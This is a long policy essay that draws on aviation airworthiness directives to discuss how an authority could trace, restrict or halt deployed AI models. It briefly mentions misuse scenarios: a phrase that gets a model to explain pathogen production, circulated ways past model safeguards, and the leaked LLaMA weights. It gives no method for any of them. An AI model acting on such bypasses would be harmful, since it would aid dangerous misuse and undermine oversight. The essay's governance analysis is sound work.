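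The gap matters less for a hosted model than it would in aviation, since the developer can cut off users in every country at once. But a hospital in Brazil could then lose a service because of an American order that no Brazilian authority had any say in. If the weights have been downloaded, the American order would generally have no force in Brazil, and the copies there would keep running until a Brazilian authority issued its own order.

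### Who knows where a model is in use

An AI model can reach its users in several ways, and each leaves different people with the knowledge and the power to act.

| How the model arrives | Who knows it is in use | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct account with the developer | The developer knows the account holder, but not always the product | The developer |
| Resale through a cloud service | The cloud company knows the customer; the developer may not | The cloud company, or the developer if its contract allows |
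| Product built on another product | Each firm knows its own supplier and its own customers | Any firm higher up the chain |
| Fine-tuned version (a copy trained further) | The host, if it runs on the developer's or a cloud company's servers; otherwise whoever trained it and whoever they told | The host, or else each user |
| Downloaded weights | The user; a download site can count downloads, but not copies in use | Each user |

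An authority can halt a hosted model completely without finding any of the products that use it, because the developer and the cloud companies can turn it off centrally. It needs to trace products when it wants to do something less disruptive, such as halting the model only in products that let it run commands without a person's approval, or warning hospitals a week ahead. Narrow orders therefore need better records than broad ones, which is a drawback because they usually do less damage.

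The hospital that gets Claude through a software firm and Amazon is in much the same position as American Airlines. There may be nobody in this chain who has a complete list of Claude's users. To assemble one, an authority would have to ask Amazon for its Claude customers, then ask each of them for theirs, and continue until it reached customers who don't supply Claude to anyone else.

The answers could also go out of date quickly. A software firm can replace the model in its product overnight, or send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Extinguishers have a milder version of this problem, because a shop can refill one with another supplier's gas without changing the label. The FAA therefore asked about the most recent fill. A halt order could require firms to report which models a product uses now and which it switches to when the usual one fails, since a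 halted model might otherwise return as a backup.

A hash can serve as something like a part number for downloaded weights. It is a short code that software computes from a file's contents. Every exact copy has the same hash, so it can't be used like a serial number to track individual copies. The hash also changes if someone fine-tunes the model or compresses the file to run on a smaller computer, even though the fault may remain. An order that relied on hashes alone would miss most altered copies.

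### What records exist

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. Annex XII sets the minimum contents. These include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of systems it can go into, its release date, its license and the technical means needed to integrate it.

Article 53 and Annex XII of the EU AI Act require a model's developer to give documentation to companies that build on the model, much as an engine comes with a manual. Neither requires those companies to tell the developer what they have built. Free, open-source models with public weights are the hardest to trace, and the documentation duty doesn't apply to them unless they pose a systemic risk.

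A little information about downstream use does reach regulators. A company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office if it thinks the model's provider has broken the rules. When the Commission decides whether a model poses a systemic risk, it can also consider how many registered business users the model has, and it presumes that a model with at least 10,000 in the EU has a high impact on the EU market. This count doesn't identify the users, but the Commission could perhaps get their names by using its power to request information from the provider, much as CFM and the others used the High Court to get AOG's sales records.

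Developers publish very little on the subject. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the use of models after release and the effects of that use were among the topics on which companies were most opaque. The index scores 13 companies on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about its use, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* points out, though developers of open models tend to be somewhat more transparent overall.

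These scores measure what companies tell the public. A developer with a poor score may still have an excellent customer database, and an authority with the right legal power could ask for it. There may be no such database for downloaded weights.

Component inventories are probably the closest thing AI has to maintenance records. Software companies already use a "software bill of materials", a list of the components in a program, to check quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have had fields for AI models since 2023 and 2024 respectively. A firm could record a model's name, version and supplier in the same file as its other components. But firms may leave these fields blank, and much depends on whether customers insist that they be filled in.

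A halting authority needs to know which products contain a given model, but inventories are organized by product. Finding those products may not require a central register, since aviation has none for appliances. The FAA publishes the part number, and thousands of operators check their own records. For AI, the same approach would require each firm to keep an accurate inventory, search it when an order comes out and report what it finds. If reports were due within 10 days, as under an emergency AD, the authority would have a first count before it had to make most other decisions.

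Some of those reports would be wrong, and a few dishonest. A supplier could sell access to a halted model under another name, which is easier than forging a Safran certificate. Investigators can compare a product's answers with those of the suspected model, somewhat like EASA testing the gas instead of trusting the paperwork. The comparison is less reliable than chemical analysis because fine-tuning or a long set of instructions can change how a model answers.

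### Orders over downloaded weights

A developer can take down its official files and stop releasing updates, but an order to stop copies already downloaded has to bind the people who run them, as an airworthiness directive binds aircraft operators.

Such an order could identify the model by name, version and hash, and list the fine-tuned versions the authority knows about. It could forbid anyone to run or share these models, and require websites to remove the files. The ban on fitting stored spares would become a ban on loading archived copies.

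The first difficulty is notifying users. According to SKYbrary, an emergency AD binds only those who actually receive it. The FAA can mail one to aircraft owners because it has their addresses, but nobody has the addresses of everyone who downloaded a model. The authority would have to publish the order, which many users would never hear of, and rely on what the FAA's draft manual calls constructive notice, the legal presumption that the public knows about a rule once the government has published it.

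Enforcement would work best against organizations that someone already supervises. Inspectors visit hospitals and banks, auditors ask companies about their software, and cloud companies can shut down a customer's server if they learn what is running on it. A large website that hosts weights would probably remove the files within hours. These measures would miss a copy on a private computer or on a server in a country that ignores the order. Unlike an airplane, which has a registration number on its side and has to land somewhere, such a copy can run unnoticed for years.

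The order may still be useful, depending on who would cause the harm. If an open-weight model sometimes misread drug doses, almost everyone using it to read them would want to stop, and a clear public notice would be enough to get most of them to do so. The AOG case went roughly this way. The European notice only asked companies to check their records and recommended replacing the parts, but American Airlines grounded the aircraft that might be affected.

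If the danger is instead that the model helps people make a pathogen, the users who matter most would ignore the order. The order could still make the model harder to find and give prosecutors grounds to charge people. But the authority couldn't treat the danger as removed, however many hospitals and banks reported deleting their copies.

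## Setting the deadline and the required action

An airworthiness directive (AD) has to tell operators what to do and by when. The two decisions depend on each other, because a one-hour inspection can be due next week, but a manufacturer may need a year to produce enough of a new part. The time allowed reflects how severe the problem is, according to EASA's public guide *What are Airworthiness Directives?*, last updated in August 2026. If the work is due in less than 30 days, EASA normally issues an emergency AD and skips the public consultation.

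### Thresholds, grace periods and spare parts

Many mechanical parts weaken with use, so the FAA often bases the deadline for the required work on a part's age. The FAA's draft manual uses the term "compliance threshold" for the point in a product's life by which the owner must act. If airplanes are developing fatigue cracks at 10,000 landings, for example, an engineer might require a first inspection before each airplane reaches 5,000.

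Some airplanes will already have passed the threshold when the directive takes effect. The FAA adds a grace period, starting on the effective date, to avoid grounding them unnecessarily. One sample rule in the manual sets the deadline at 5,000 total flight hours or 300 flight hours after the effective date, whichever is later. An airplane with 1,000 hours on that date has until 5,000 hours, and one with 9,000 hours has until 9,300.

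The drafter also has to choose a unit for the deadline, such as landings for a landing gear problem or calendar months for corrosion, which continues while an airplane is parked. Drafters shouldn't use "at the next 'C' check" (a major scheduled inspection) as the only deadline, because each airline has its own maintenance schedule.

When setting a grace period, engineers weigh the urgency of the danger against the time the work takes, operators' maintenance schedules and the supply of replacement parts. According to the manual, if the FAA can't manage the risk within the supply of parts, "grounding must occur". Suppose 400 airplanes need a new part and the manufacturer can ship 40 a month. If inspections can keep the risk acceptable for ten months, every airplane can keep flying until its part arrives. If inspections can keep it acceptable for only three months, 120 airplanes will have the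 part by then and the other 280 must stop flying.

A substitute model is the nearest thing an AI model has to a spare part. A shortage of good substitutes could justify a longer deadline for a halt order, but only while the danger stayed tolerable. Otherwise the products would have to stop, even if their makers had no replacement model.

### How the FAA estimates engine risk

The FAA published figures for how much risk is tolerable from airliner engines in Advisory Circular 39-8, *Continued Airworthiness Assessments of Powerplant and Auxiliary Power Unit Installations* (2003). The FAA still describes the circular on its *Engines and Propellers* page as the foundation of propulsion risk management for commercial transport airplanes. The FAA's draft replacement, *Continued Airworthiness Assessment Methodologies of Powerplant and Auxiliary Power Unit Installations*, has the same figures. Neither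 document is binding, and the FAA can issue a directive without doing any of the calculations in them.

An engineer first counts the airplanes exposed to the problem, combining all types that have the same faulty engine. The engineer then estimates the "risk factor", the number of failures to expect over a given period. Most engine failures do little harm, so the engineer multiplies this number by a "hazard ratio", the share of failures likely to have a serious outcome. The engineer repeats the calculation for each possible remedy and deadline.

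The circular grades outcomes by level. Level 3 includes a rapid loss of cabin pressure, a fire that spreads beyond the engine's fire zone, and substantial damage to the airplane. Level 4 includes a forced landing, a serious injury, or a death. Level 5 means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. It has no figures of its own, but the level 4 figures mostly cover it.

| | Level 3 or worse | Level 4 or worse |
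|---|---|---|
| Expected events in the whole fleet while operators carry out the fix | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Risk per flight during that time | 4 in 100,000 | 4 in 1 million |
| Risk per flight in the long term | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion |

A repair program should meet the short-term limits on both total risk and risk per flight, at both levels. The total usually matters more for a large fleet, and the risk per flight for a small one. The per-flight limit is quite high. At 4 in 100,000, a single fault starts to add more level 3 risk than all other causes combined, including crew error.

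For a single problem, an expected 0.1 level 4 events means a 9.5% chance of at least one. But a fleet can have many problems over its life. With seven of them, each held to 0.1, the expected number of events is 0.7, and the chance of at least one is about 50%. The FAA therefore treats the figures as upper limits and expects engineers to reduce the risk further when they reasonably can.

The circular also says the FAA should consider immediate action if, within 60 days, the expected number of events would exceed the short-term limit or the risk per flight would exceed its limit. "Immediate" can mean anything from before the next flight to within 60 days. Grounding is for cases that call for immediate action and in which no less burdensome remedy would work.

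### A worked example

Suppose an engine fails once in every 2 million flights, and the airplanes that use it make 6,000 flights a day. Over 90 days they make 540,000 flights, so the expected number of failures is 540,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 0.27. Over 20 days it is 0.06.

If all these airplanes have two engines, the crew can normally land on one after the other fails. Suppose one failure in 50 still leads to a level 4 event, perhaps because debris hits the cabin. The expected number of level 4 events in 90 days is then 0.27 ÷ 50, or about 0.005. This is far below 0.1, so a 90-day deadline looks acceptable.

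Now suppose half the flights are by a type of airplane with only one engine. When that engine fails, the pilot has to make a forced landing, which is always a level 4 event.

| | 20 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected engine failures | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Expected level 4 events if all the airplanes have two engines | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Expected level 4 events if half the flights are by single-engine airplanes | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

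A 90-day deadline is now too long because the fleet would reach the limit of 0.1 after about 65 days, although the engine is no less reliable than before. The FAA could set a shorter deadline for everyone, or give the single-engine airplanes 20 days and the others 90. The second option would be cheaper and remove nearly as much risk.

The single-engine case falls slightly outside the method's scope, since the circular covers only transport category airplanes, which have more than one engine. The method also counts events rather than people, so a forced landing by a four-seat airplane counts the same as one by an airliner. The FAA sometimes also estimates how many people each event would seriously injure.

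The drafter of an AI halt order needs to know how much harm the same fault does in each product. A model that occasionally invents a number may be a nuisance in a program that drafts advertisements and dangerous in one that calculates drug doses. One order could give the two products different deadlines. But AI has no agreed equivalent of the 0.1 limit, so whoever issues the order would have to choose a figure and justify it.

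### The CFM56-7B fan blades, 2016 to 2018

These calculations depend on the failure rate, which is hard to estimate after a single failure. The FAA acted too late on the CFM56-7B, an engine used on the Boeing 737.

On August 27, 2016, a fan blade broke off one of these engines as a Southwest Airlines 737 climbed out of New Orleans. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the blade damaged the engine's inlet, and part of the inlet punctured the fuselage. The cabin lost pressure, but the crew landed at Pensacola, Florida, and none of the 104 people on board was hurt. A fatigue crack had grown under the coating at the blade's root. Investigators found cracks in six more blades from the same engine.

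That November, the engine's maker, CFM, introduced a more sensitive crack test for overhauls. In March 2017 it added an ultrasonic inspection that mechanics could do with the engine still on the wing. The FAA proposed a directive in August 2017, a year after the accident. According to *‘Uncontained’ CFM56-7 FBO Failures*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, the proposal's criterion was 15,000 flight cycles (a cycle is roughly one flight) since the last shop visit. CFM wanted a shorter deadline. Southwest opposed the change. It said that 109 of its engines were affected and that it didn't track fan blade cycles by serial number.

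The FAA still hadn't issued a final rule on April 17, 2018, when another Southwest 737 lost a fan blade after leaving New York. Part of the engine's cowling hit the fuselage near a window, and the window came out. One passenger died and eight had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, mechanics hadn't found the crack in the blade at the engine's 2012 overhaul or in later visual checks.

Three days later the FAA and EASA issued emergency ADs. The FAA gave airlines 20 days to inspect every blade with at least 30,000 cycles since new and required them to remove any cracked blade before the next flight.

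Even if the FAA had finished its first rule sooner, the rule would probably not have required an inspection of the engine that failed in 2018. AIN's *NTSB* (2018) reported that the engine had flown 10,712 cycles since its overhaul, well short of the proposed 15,000. The blade had flown 32,636 cycles since new. The emergency AD counted cycles since new, so it would have covered the blade.

The FAA kept adjusting the requirements. In May, its *Airworthiness Directives; CFM International S.A. Turbofan Engines* (2018) extended the inspections to all CFM56-7B engines and required them to be repeated. In October the FAA shortened the interval between inspections after CFM did more analysis. By November CFM was recommending a first inspection before 17,000 cycles for younger blades, little more than half the emergency figure. The NTSB's *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization* (2019)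 reported ten FAA and EASA directives on these inspections and 23 cracked blades in all.

What the FAA knew in 2017 gave some support for the delay. One failure among thousands of airplanes suggests a low rate, and the first accident had injured nobody. But the FAA's own circular recommends caution when no level 4 event has happened yet and there are no suitable data from elsewhere. It suggests assuming that the next failure will be a level 4 event. An engineer who knew only about the Pensacola accident would then use a hazard ratio of one in two. That may be too pessimistic, but it's a better starting point than assuming that the next loss of cabin pressure will also injure nobody.

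The procedure also makes a lenient first deadline hard to shorten. The FAA has to publish a supplemental proposal first, as it does when it adds items to a proposed rule, and that takes more time. A drafter who is unsure about a halt order's deadline should therefore propose the shorter one and relax it later.

### When the remedy adds risk

A strict order can also do harm, as critics argued in a dispute over cylinders for small airplanes. In August 2016 the FAA issued AD 2016-16-12 on replacement cylinders that ECi had made for certain Continental piston engines, after some cylinder heads had separated from their barrels. Owners had to inspect the cylinders repeatedly and remove them after a set number of hours, often long before the engine was due for an overhaul.

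Critics said mass removal of cylinders would create more danger than it prevented. To take off a cylinder, a mechanic has to loosen bolts that also help hold the crankcase together. If the mechanic doesn't tighten them properly afterward, a bearing can shift and the engine can fail. The critics thought owners were better off leaving cylinders in place if they kept passing inspections.

The FAA disagreed, replying that replacing cylinders is ordinary maintenance that mechanics can do safely if they follow the published instructions. But it phased in the removals according to how many hours each cylinder had run.

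This reply is only partly convincing, because some mechanics won't follow the instructions. In its engine circular, the FAA acknowledges that maintenance errors have caused many multi-engine shutdowns, and it asks engineers to look for unforeseen harm from corrective actions. The dispute called for an estimate of how often the work itself causes a failure. Suppose owners replace the cylinders on 5,000 engines and this prevents three failures. If one job in 10,000 causes a failure, the work causes 0.5 failures and is worth doing. If one job in 1,000 does, the critics are right, because the work causes five failures to prevent three.

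An authority could make the same comparison before it halts an AI model. A hospital with one weekend to change models may skip most of its testing, and the new model could make mistakes that the old one didn't. A longer deadline would give the hospital time to test but would also prolong the original danger.

### Two affected engines on one airplane

The FAA can sometimes greatly reduce a danger by changing which parts operators use together. In January 2016 the crew of a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 had to shut down one of its GEnx engines in flight. Ice had come off the fan blades, which then rubbed against the engine casing, and the vibration damaged the engine. The other engine, an older version with more clearance around the blades, kept running.

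That April the FAA gave airlines 150 days to make sure no 787 flew with two unmodified engines of the newer version. Airlines could modify one engine or swap it for one of the older version, and leave the other as it was for the time being.

The rule makes sense because ice can affect both engines on the same flight. If each engine had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing for unrelated reasons, both would fail on only 1 flight in 10 billion. If the same ice disabled both, the chance could be close to 1 in 100,000. Under the FAA's draft circular, an engine shutdown whose only effect is lost thrust isn't normally a concern at rates below 2 in 10,000 cycles, but this tolerance doesn't apply when one cause can affect several engines at once. For faults that appear early in an engine's life, the 2003 circular also lists "staggering" engines, so that those on the same airplane differ in age, as a practical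 immediate measure.

The AI counterpart would forbid a firm from using the affected model both to do a task and to check it. Many firms have one copy of a model write code and another copy review it. If the model tends to overlook a certain security flaw, the copy reviewing the code will probably overlook it too. Under this rule, the firm could keep using the affected model to write code but have a different model, or a person, review it.

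This would be much less disruptive than a halt, but it would also give less protection than the GEnx rule did. Either engine can keep a 787 in the air, whereas a reviewer catches only some of the writer's mistakes. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses, since they learn from much of the same text. The authority should test which pairs of models make the same mistakes before it relies on the rule. It would also need to ban pairs that are nearly the same model, such as a model and a lightly retrained copy of it.

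### When an order can withhold its reasons

In early 2011 the FAA ordered US airlines to disable or remove the chemical oxygen generators in airliner lavatories, which supply the drop-down masks if the cabin loses pressure. The order covered about 6,000 airplanes of many types, and airlines had about three weeks to comply. The FAA notified the airlines but didn't explain the order to the public until the work was done. It then said that the generators were a security risk and that publicizing this earlier could have endangered passengers.

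The remedy meant that anyone in a lavatory during a loss of pressure would have no mask. The FAA evidently thought this less dangerous than letting someone tamper with a generator behind a locked door. In 2012 it ordered airlines to put oxygen back in the lavatories, using systems that met the rules, and gave them about three years to do it.

The FAA sends an emergency airworthiness directive straight to operators, so it can act before it publishes anything. The draft manual also has separate instructions for directives that contain sensitive security information, including information whose release would be "detrimental to transportation safety or security". US administrative law lets an agency skip public notice if notice would defeat the action's purpose, but according to the manual, the FAA generally doesn't use this exception for directives.

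An authority that halts an AI model might have a similar reason for secrecy. Suppose it learns that a certain phrase makes a model explain how to produce a pathogen. Publishing the phrase with a 20-day deadline would give dangerous people 20 days to use it. The authority should at least withhold the phrase. In most cases it could still say publicly that the order concerns biological weapons, which would let outsiders judge whether the response was proportionate.

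Once a developer has switched off a hosted model, nobody can use the phrase on it. The authority should then explain its reasons, unless the same phrase works on other models that are still running. With open-weight models, the danger may never go away, but keeping the reasons secret is also less practical, because thousands of strangers would have to act and many will want to know why.

Secrecy can also hide a weak case. A company can challenge an airworthiness directive in court, where judges check whether the record supports the agency's factual conclusions. A halt order could keep that protection if the developer and a judge saw the full grounds in private. It should also set a date by which the authority must publish its reasons or justify further secrecy to the judge. The airlines in 2011 knew what to do and could see that it was possible, but an order that told a developer to "fix"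 a model without saying what was wrong with it would be almost useless.

### Four ways to restrict a model

The FAA's engine circular describes an accident in which a thrust reverser, which helps an airplane slow down after landing, deployed in flight and the pilot lost control. Investigators couldn't readily explain why it had deployed or why the pilot couldn't recover. Regulators had the reversers locked so the airplanes could keep flying without them. They later allowed airlines to unlock the reversers if mechanics checked the system regularly. The permanent fix was a redesign. A halt order for a foundation model could likewise begin by disabling one function.

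**Disabling a function** means that the developer or the product's maker blocks one ability, such as running commands on a computer, and leaves the rest. Google did this voluntarily in February 2024, when users complained about historically inaccurate pictures and it paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people but kept the chatbot running. This option suits a danger that comes from one identifiable function, if users can't easily get around the block.

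An order could **limit use** of the model without removing its abilities. It could cap how long the model works without supervision, require a person to approve its medical advice, or forbid firms to let it check its own work. In February 2023 Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five exchanges per conversation because long conversations had led to strange and hostile answers. An FAA directive can similarly add a restriction to the limitations section of a flight manual, which pilots must obey.

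**Restricting the model to vetted users** could keep it available to hospitals and security researchers while shutting out anonymous users. This works only if the developer keeps control of the model. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

**Halting the model entirely** means everyone must stop using it, including people whose use is harmless. As with grounding, an authority should save this for a serious danger that none of the milder options would control in time.

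These options run from mild to severe for users as a whole, but the order can differ for individual users. A firm whose only product is a programming assistant may lose its whole business when the model can no longer run commands. A large hospital that passes the vetting might not notice any change.

An authority would have to test whether a partial restriction works. The developer could try to break its own block, let outside testers try too, and report the results within 10 days, as under an emergency AD. If the block failed, the authority would impose a more severe restriction. Under the FAA's circular, the passage of time since the first assessment doesn't justify unduly extending the repair program. Likewise, a developer shouldn't get another month just because nothing went wrong in the last one.

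The first order should also contain only what the emergency requires. The FAA generally can't use an emergency AD to impose a long-term repair that could wait for public comment. It can order a temporary measure now, mention the permanent repair as an option, and propose making it compulsory later. A halt order could likewise disable a function at once. The regulator could later hold an ordinary proceeding on how the developer must retrain the model, and outside experts could comment on the plan.

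### Why misuse needs a different kind of deadline

Most engine deadlines rely on some regularity in how parts fail. In the blade that broke in 2016, the crack took about 15,000 cycles to grow from a barely measurable depth to failure. The other cracked blades that inspectors had found by January 2020 had flown an average of about 33,000 cycles. Because these cracks grow slowly and appear mostly in old blades, the FAA has a basis for setting a threshold, a grace period and an interval for repeat inspections.

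A model's parameters don't wear out, so a two-year-old model gives the same kinds of answers as it did when new, unless someone changes it or uses it differently. An age threshold would therefore make little sense, but the rest of the FAA's method still works fairly well for accidental errors. If a model misreads a dose once in 5 million requests and hospitals send it 200,000 requests a day, the expected number of misread doses is 0.04 a day, or 0.8 in 20 days. Halving the requests would halve the expected errors.

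Deliberate misuse is different, because a person who wants to make a pathogen chooses when to try and will keep trying until something works. If ordinary users send half as many requests, this person's chances stay the same. A year without an incident may mean only that nobody capable has tried yet, or that someone has and nobody found out. The rate of misuse can also jump suddenly. When one person posts a way past a model's safeguards online, thousands of others can copy it the same day, whereas a crack in one fan blade doesn't make other blades crack.

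Announcing a deadline can also increase the danger. If an authority announces that a model will be shut down in 20 days, anyone planning to misuse it knows to hurry. If the model is open-weight, people may rush to download copies before websites remove them. A 20-day deadline for inspecting engine blades doesn't have this effect, because an airline's knowing the date doesn't cause cracks.

An order against misuse should usually take effect for unvetted users by the time the public hears of it. Grace periods are for people whose continued use adds little risk. If a hosted model could help someone make a pathogen, for instance, the developer could close anonymous accounts within hours and give already vetted hospitals 60 days to test a replacement. The authority would base the hospitals' deadline on how long they need for testing and how well the developer can keep everyone else out until then.

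## Counting the aircraft a component order takes out of service

An authority that has set a deadline still has to estimate how much its order will stop. An order can also stop products and services that depend on what it halts, and the size of this cascade is easy to misjudge from the number of units containing the part alone. A defect in one family of jet engines kept hundreds of Airbus aircraft on the ground for years, whereas an order on an Airbus flight computer covered about 6,000 aircraft and airlines had nearly finished the work in three days.

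### What sets the size of an aviation cascade

The number of aircraft an order can affect is the number that carry the part multiplied by the share of those that have the faulty version. The number out of service at any one time may be much smaller, and it depends on how long each repair takes and how many spares and repair slots exist.

The number of engines away for repair equals the number removed each day times the number of days each one is gone. If airlines have to remove two engines a day and each is gone for 60 days, 120 engines are away at any time. That number rises to 600 if each repair takes 300 days.

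Spare engines make the relative difference larger. With 100 spares, airlines in this example are short 20 engines when repairs take 60 days and 500 when repairs take 300 days, so making the repair five times as long makes the shortage 25 times as large.

A twin-engine jet can't fly with one engine missing, but its owner can move the remaining engine to another jet that is also missing one. A shortage of 500 engines therefore grounds between 250 and 500 aircraft, depending on how well airlines can pool their remaining engines.

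Repair time also changes with demand. If two engines arrive each day and the shops can finish only one and a half, the queue grows by about 180 engines in a year. An estimate based on the hours of work each engine needs would leave out most of that wait.

### Contaminated metal in the geared turbofan

Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan saves fuel by using a gearbox to let the fan turn more slowly than the turbine driving it. Airways lists three versions: the PW1100G for the Airbus A320neo family, the PW1500G for the Airbus A220 and the PW1900G for Embraer's E-Jet E2. Aviation Maintenance Magazine (2026) put the fleet with these engines at more than 2,600 aircraft.

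The company makes some of the engine's discs from powdered metal. AirInsight reported that powder from one of the company's plants contained microscopic iron particles, and that this contamination was the root cause of a V2500 engine failure in March 2020 in which debris broke out of the engine. If a disc bursts, the casing can't be relied on to hold the pieces because the disc is heavy and spins so fast.

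After that failure the FAA ordered ultrasonic inspections of certain turbine discs. In December 2022 a compressor rotor failed in a PW1100G as an A320neo was taking off, and the crew aborted the takeoff. The manufacturer traced the failure to a similar flaw in the metal and concluded that some parts could fail much earlier than it had thought. In August 2023 the FAA issued a directive that gave operators of certain PW1100G engines 30 days to have two turbine hubs inspected with ultrasound.

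The manufacturer had acted first, telling operators on August 4 to take an initial group of engines off their aircraft by September 15, according to RTTNews' *RTX to take $3 bln charge in Q3 due to engine issue* (2023). Its plan for the whole PW1100G fleet called for repeat inspections every 2,800 to 3,800 cycles and replacement of the discs after 5,000 to 7,000, according to Aviation News Online's *RTX counts the cost of P&W GTF manufacturing issue*. An A320neo that makes five flights a day reaches 2,800 cycles in about 18 months, so an engine that passed its first inspection would be back in the shop within roughly two years.

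Only the PW1100G turned out to be a very large problem. The *Q3 2023 Raytheon Technologies Corp Earnings Call* (October 2023) covered RTX's safety assessments of the PW1500G, PW1900G and V2500 fleets, for which the company expected no significant further cost.

### Forecasts and groundings, 2023 to 2026

Pratt & Whitney at first greatly underestimated the work. In July 2023, it expected about 200 early engine removals by mid-September, and AirInsight reported that a significant part of the fleet would need inspection within nine to twelve months. By September 11, the company expected 600 to 700 shop visits beyond those already planned, and it expected the work to run into 2026 instead of ending in late 2024.

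Much of the change came from longer repair times. RTX initially allowed about 60 days for an engine, but in September it raised this to between 250 and 300 days from removal to reinstallation. Mechanics have to take apart the core of the engine to reach the discs, and they often find other worn parts that need replacing.

| When | What the company or analysts reported |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Forecast: about 200 engines removed by mid-September, work finished by late 2024 |
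| September 2023 | Forecast: 600 to 700 extra shop visits, and an average of 350 aircraft on the ground from 2024 to 2026 |
| At the peak | About 650 A320neo-family aircraft on the ground |
| April 2026 | More than 600 aircraft with geared turbofans on the ground, for all reasons |
| July 2026 | PW1100G groundings 25% lower than at the end of 2025 |

AviTrader's *Expanded geared turbofan inspection programme puts burden on MTU Aero Engines* gives the average of 350. Airways takes the peak of 650 from the trade publication Leeham News. RTX had warned in September 2023 that as many as 650 jets might be idle in early 2024, so the peak figure may partly repeat that forecast.

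The April 2026 figure is an estimate by the investment analysts Bernstein. *RTX Q1 2026 Earnings* (Sloan, 2026) gives it as roughly 30% of the fleet. It doesn't fit the other numbers well. Six hundred aircraft would be 23% of a fleet of 2,600. RTX also said that PW1100G groundings had fallen by about 15% since the end of 2025, which would put the total then at around 700, above the supposed peak. The sources are probably counting different groups of aircraft, since some figures cover only the A320neo family and others cover all three. It seems safe to say that several hundred aircraft were still grounded in mid-2026, three years after the announcement.

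Repair shops increased their PW1100G output by 26% in 2025, Aviation Maintenance Magazine reported, even though the number of heavy, more complex visits rose 40%. By July 2026, according to RTX (2026), output was up more than 40% on the year before and the time per engine was down 23%. RTX expected groundings to keep falling for the rest of the year, but in October 24/7 Wall St.'s *RTX Beats Q3 2026 EPS by 27%* (2026) still described the inspections as continuing.

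Materials remained the tightest constraint. The castings and forgings used to repair old engines can also go into new ones, and in early 2026 RTX was dividing a limited supply between its repair shops and Airbus. Sloan reports that Airbus was "very dissatisfied" and threatened to enforce its contract. Airbus had delivered only 81 A320neos in the quarter and had pushed its target of 75 aircraft a month back to late 2027. RTX was adding a forging press in Georgia and a powder production tower in New York, but such plants take years to build. The shortage affected airlines waiting for new aircraft as well as those with grounded aircraft.

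### Who paid

RTX put the gross cost at $6 billion to $7 billion. Pratt & Whitney has 51% of the engine program, so its share came to between $3 billion and $3.5 billion, and RTX charged most of that to a single quarter in 2023. AviTrader reported that MTU, a German partner with 18%, expected to lose about €1 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, RTX still recorded about $170 million in compensation related to the powder metal.

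Engine problems at one point took as much as 20% of Air New Zealand's fleet out of service, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Airlines get grounded jets flying again, but engine bills linger* (2026). The airline leased extra aircraft and engines to protect its schedule. By August 2026 most of its own aircraft were available again, but its chief executive expected to need another 12 to 18 months to eliminate the leases and related costs. Compensation from suppliers covered only part of the costs.

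Larger customers had more aircraft idle. India's IndiGo had more than 70 on the ground in early 2024, and the Hungarian airline Wizz Air had more than 40.

### Which losses came from the directives

The directives account for only part of these losses. Bernstein attributed about two-thirds of the April 2026 groundings, or roughly 400 aircraft, to the powder-metal inspections. That is not far above the average of 350 that the company had forecast, but it is still a poor result because the work was supposed to be ending that year.

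Most of the other third probably reflects ordinary wear. The geared turbofan burns 3% to 4% less fuel than its main rival, the LEAP, but it needs shop maintenance sooner. Sloan cites Bernstein's figures of about 4,000 cycles between shop visits in harsh conditions such as heat and dust, compared with 8,000 for the LEAP. RTX's finance chief also pointed out that some of the aircraft were on the ground for reasons unrelated to their engines.

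The 2023 inspections can't have caused the groundings at the Indian airline Go First. It filed for insolvency in May 2023, blaming Pratt & Whitney engines for grounding about half its A320neo fleet, more than two months before the engine maker announced the wider powder-metal problem. Air New Zealand's 20% has more than one cause, since the airline was also short of Rolls-Royce engines for its Boeing 787s.

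Financial totals are even harder to divide by cause. Six large US airline operations spent about 68% more on engine work in 2025 than in 2019, according to BNN Bloomberg, while their flying hours rose only about 10%. The government data behind this comparison don't show why spending rose. Pratt & Whitney also took a $363 million charge in the third quarter of 2026 over a customer's bankruptcy, but 24/7 Wall St. doesn't name the customer or connect the bankruptcy to the inspections.

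One cause can also worsen another. An engine in for a disc inspection takes a shop slot that a worn engine would have used, so the worn engine waits longer. Analysts might count the worn engine's aircraft under "durability" even though the inspections caused part of the delay. A fair estimate would compare what happened with what would have happened without the inspections. RTX attempted this with its figure of 600 to 700 extra shop visits, which counted only visits beyond its forecast from the start of 2023.

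Airlines might have avoided only a small part of the $7 billion in losses if the FAA had done nothing about the defect. Pratt & Whitney had already told operators to remove engines when the FAA issued its August directive, and most airlines would presumably have complied even if the directive had not made removal mandatory.

### The A320 computer order of November 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots. Several people were hurt, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the elevator and aileron computer, which follows the pilots' commands to move the surfaces that pitch and roll the airplane. The weakness was in a recent version of the computer's software.

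Airbus warned operators on November 28, and EASA issued an emergency AD the same day. The directive affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320-family jets in service. From the end of November 29, airlines could not carry passengers on an affected aircraft until they had fixed it. The deadline was much harsher than the one for the geared turbofan, and it fell on the Thanksgiving weekend, one of the busiest of the year in the United States.

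For most of the fleet, the fix was to reload the previous software version, which took two to three hours. According to press estimates at the time, about 900 older aircraft needed new hardware.

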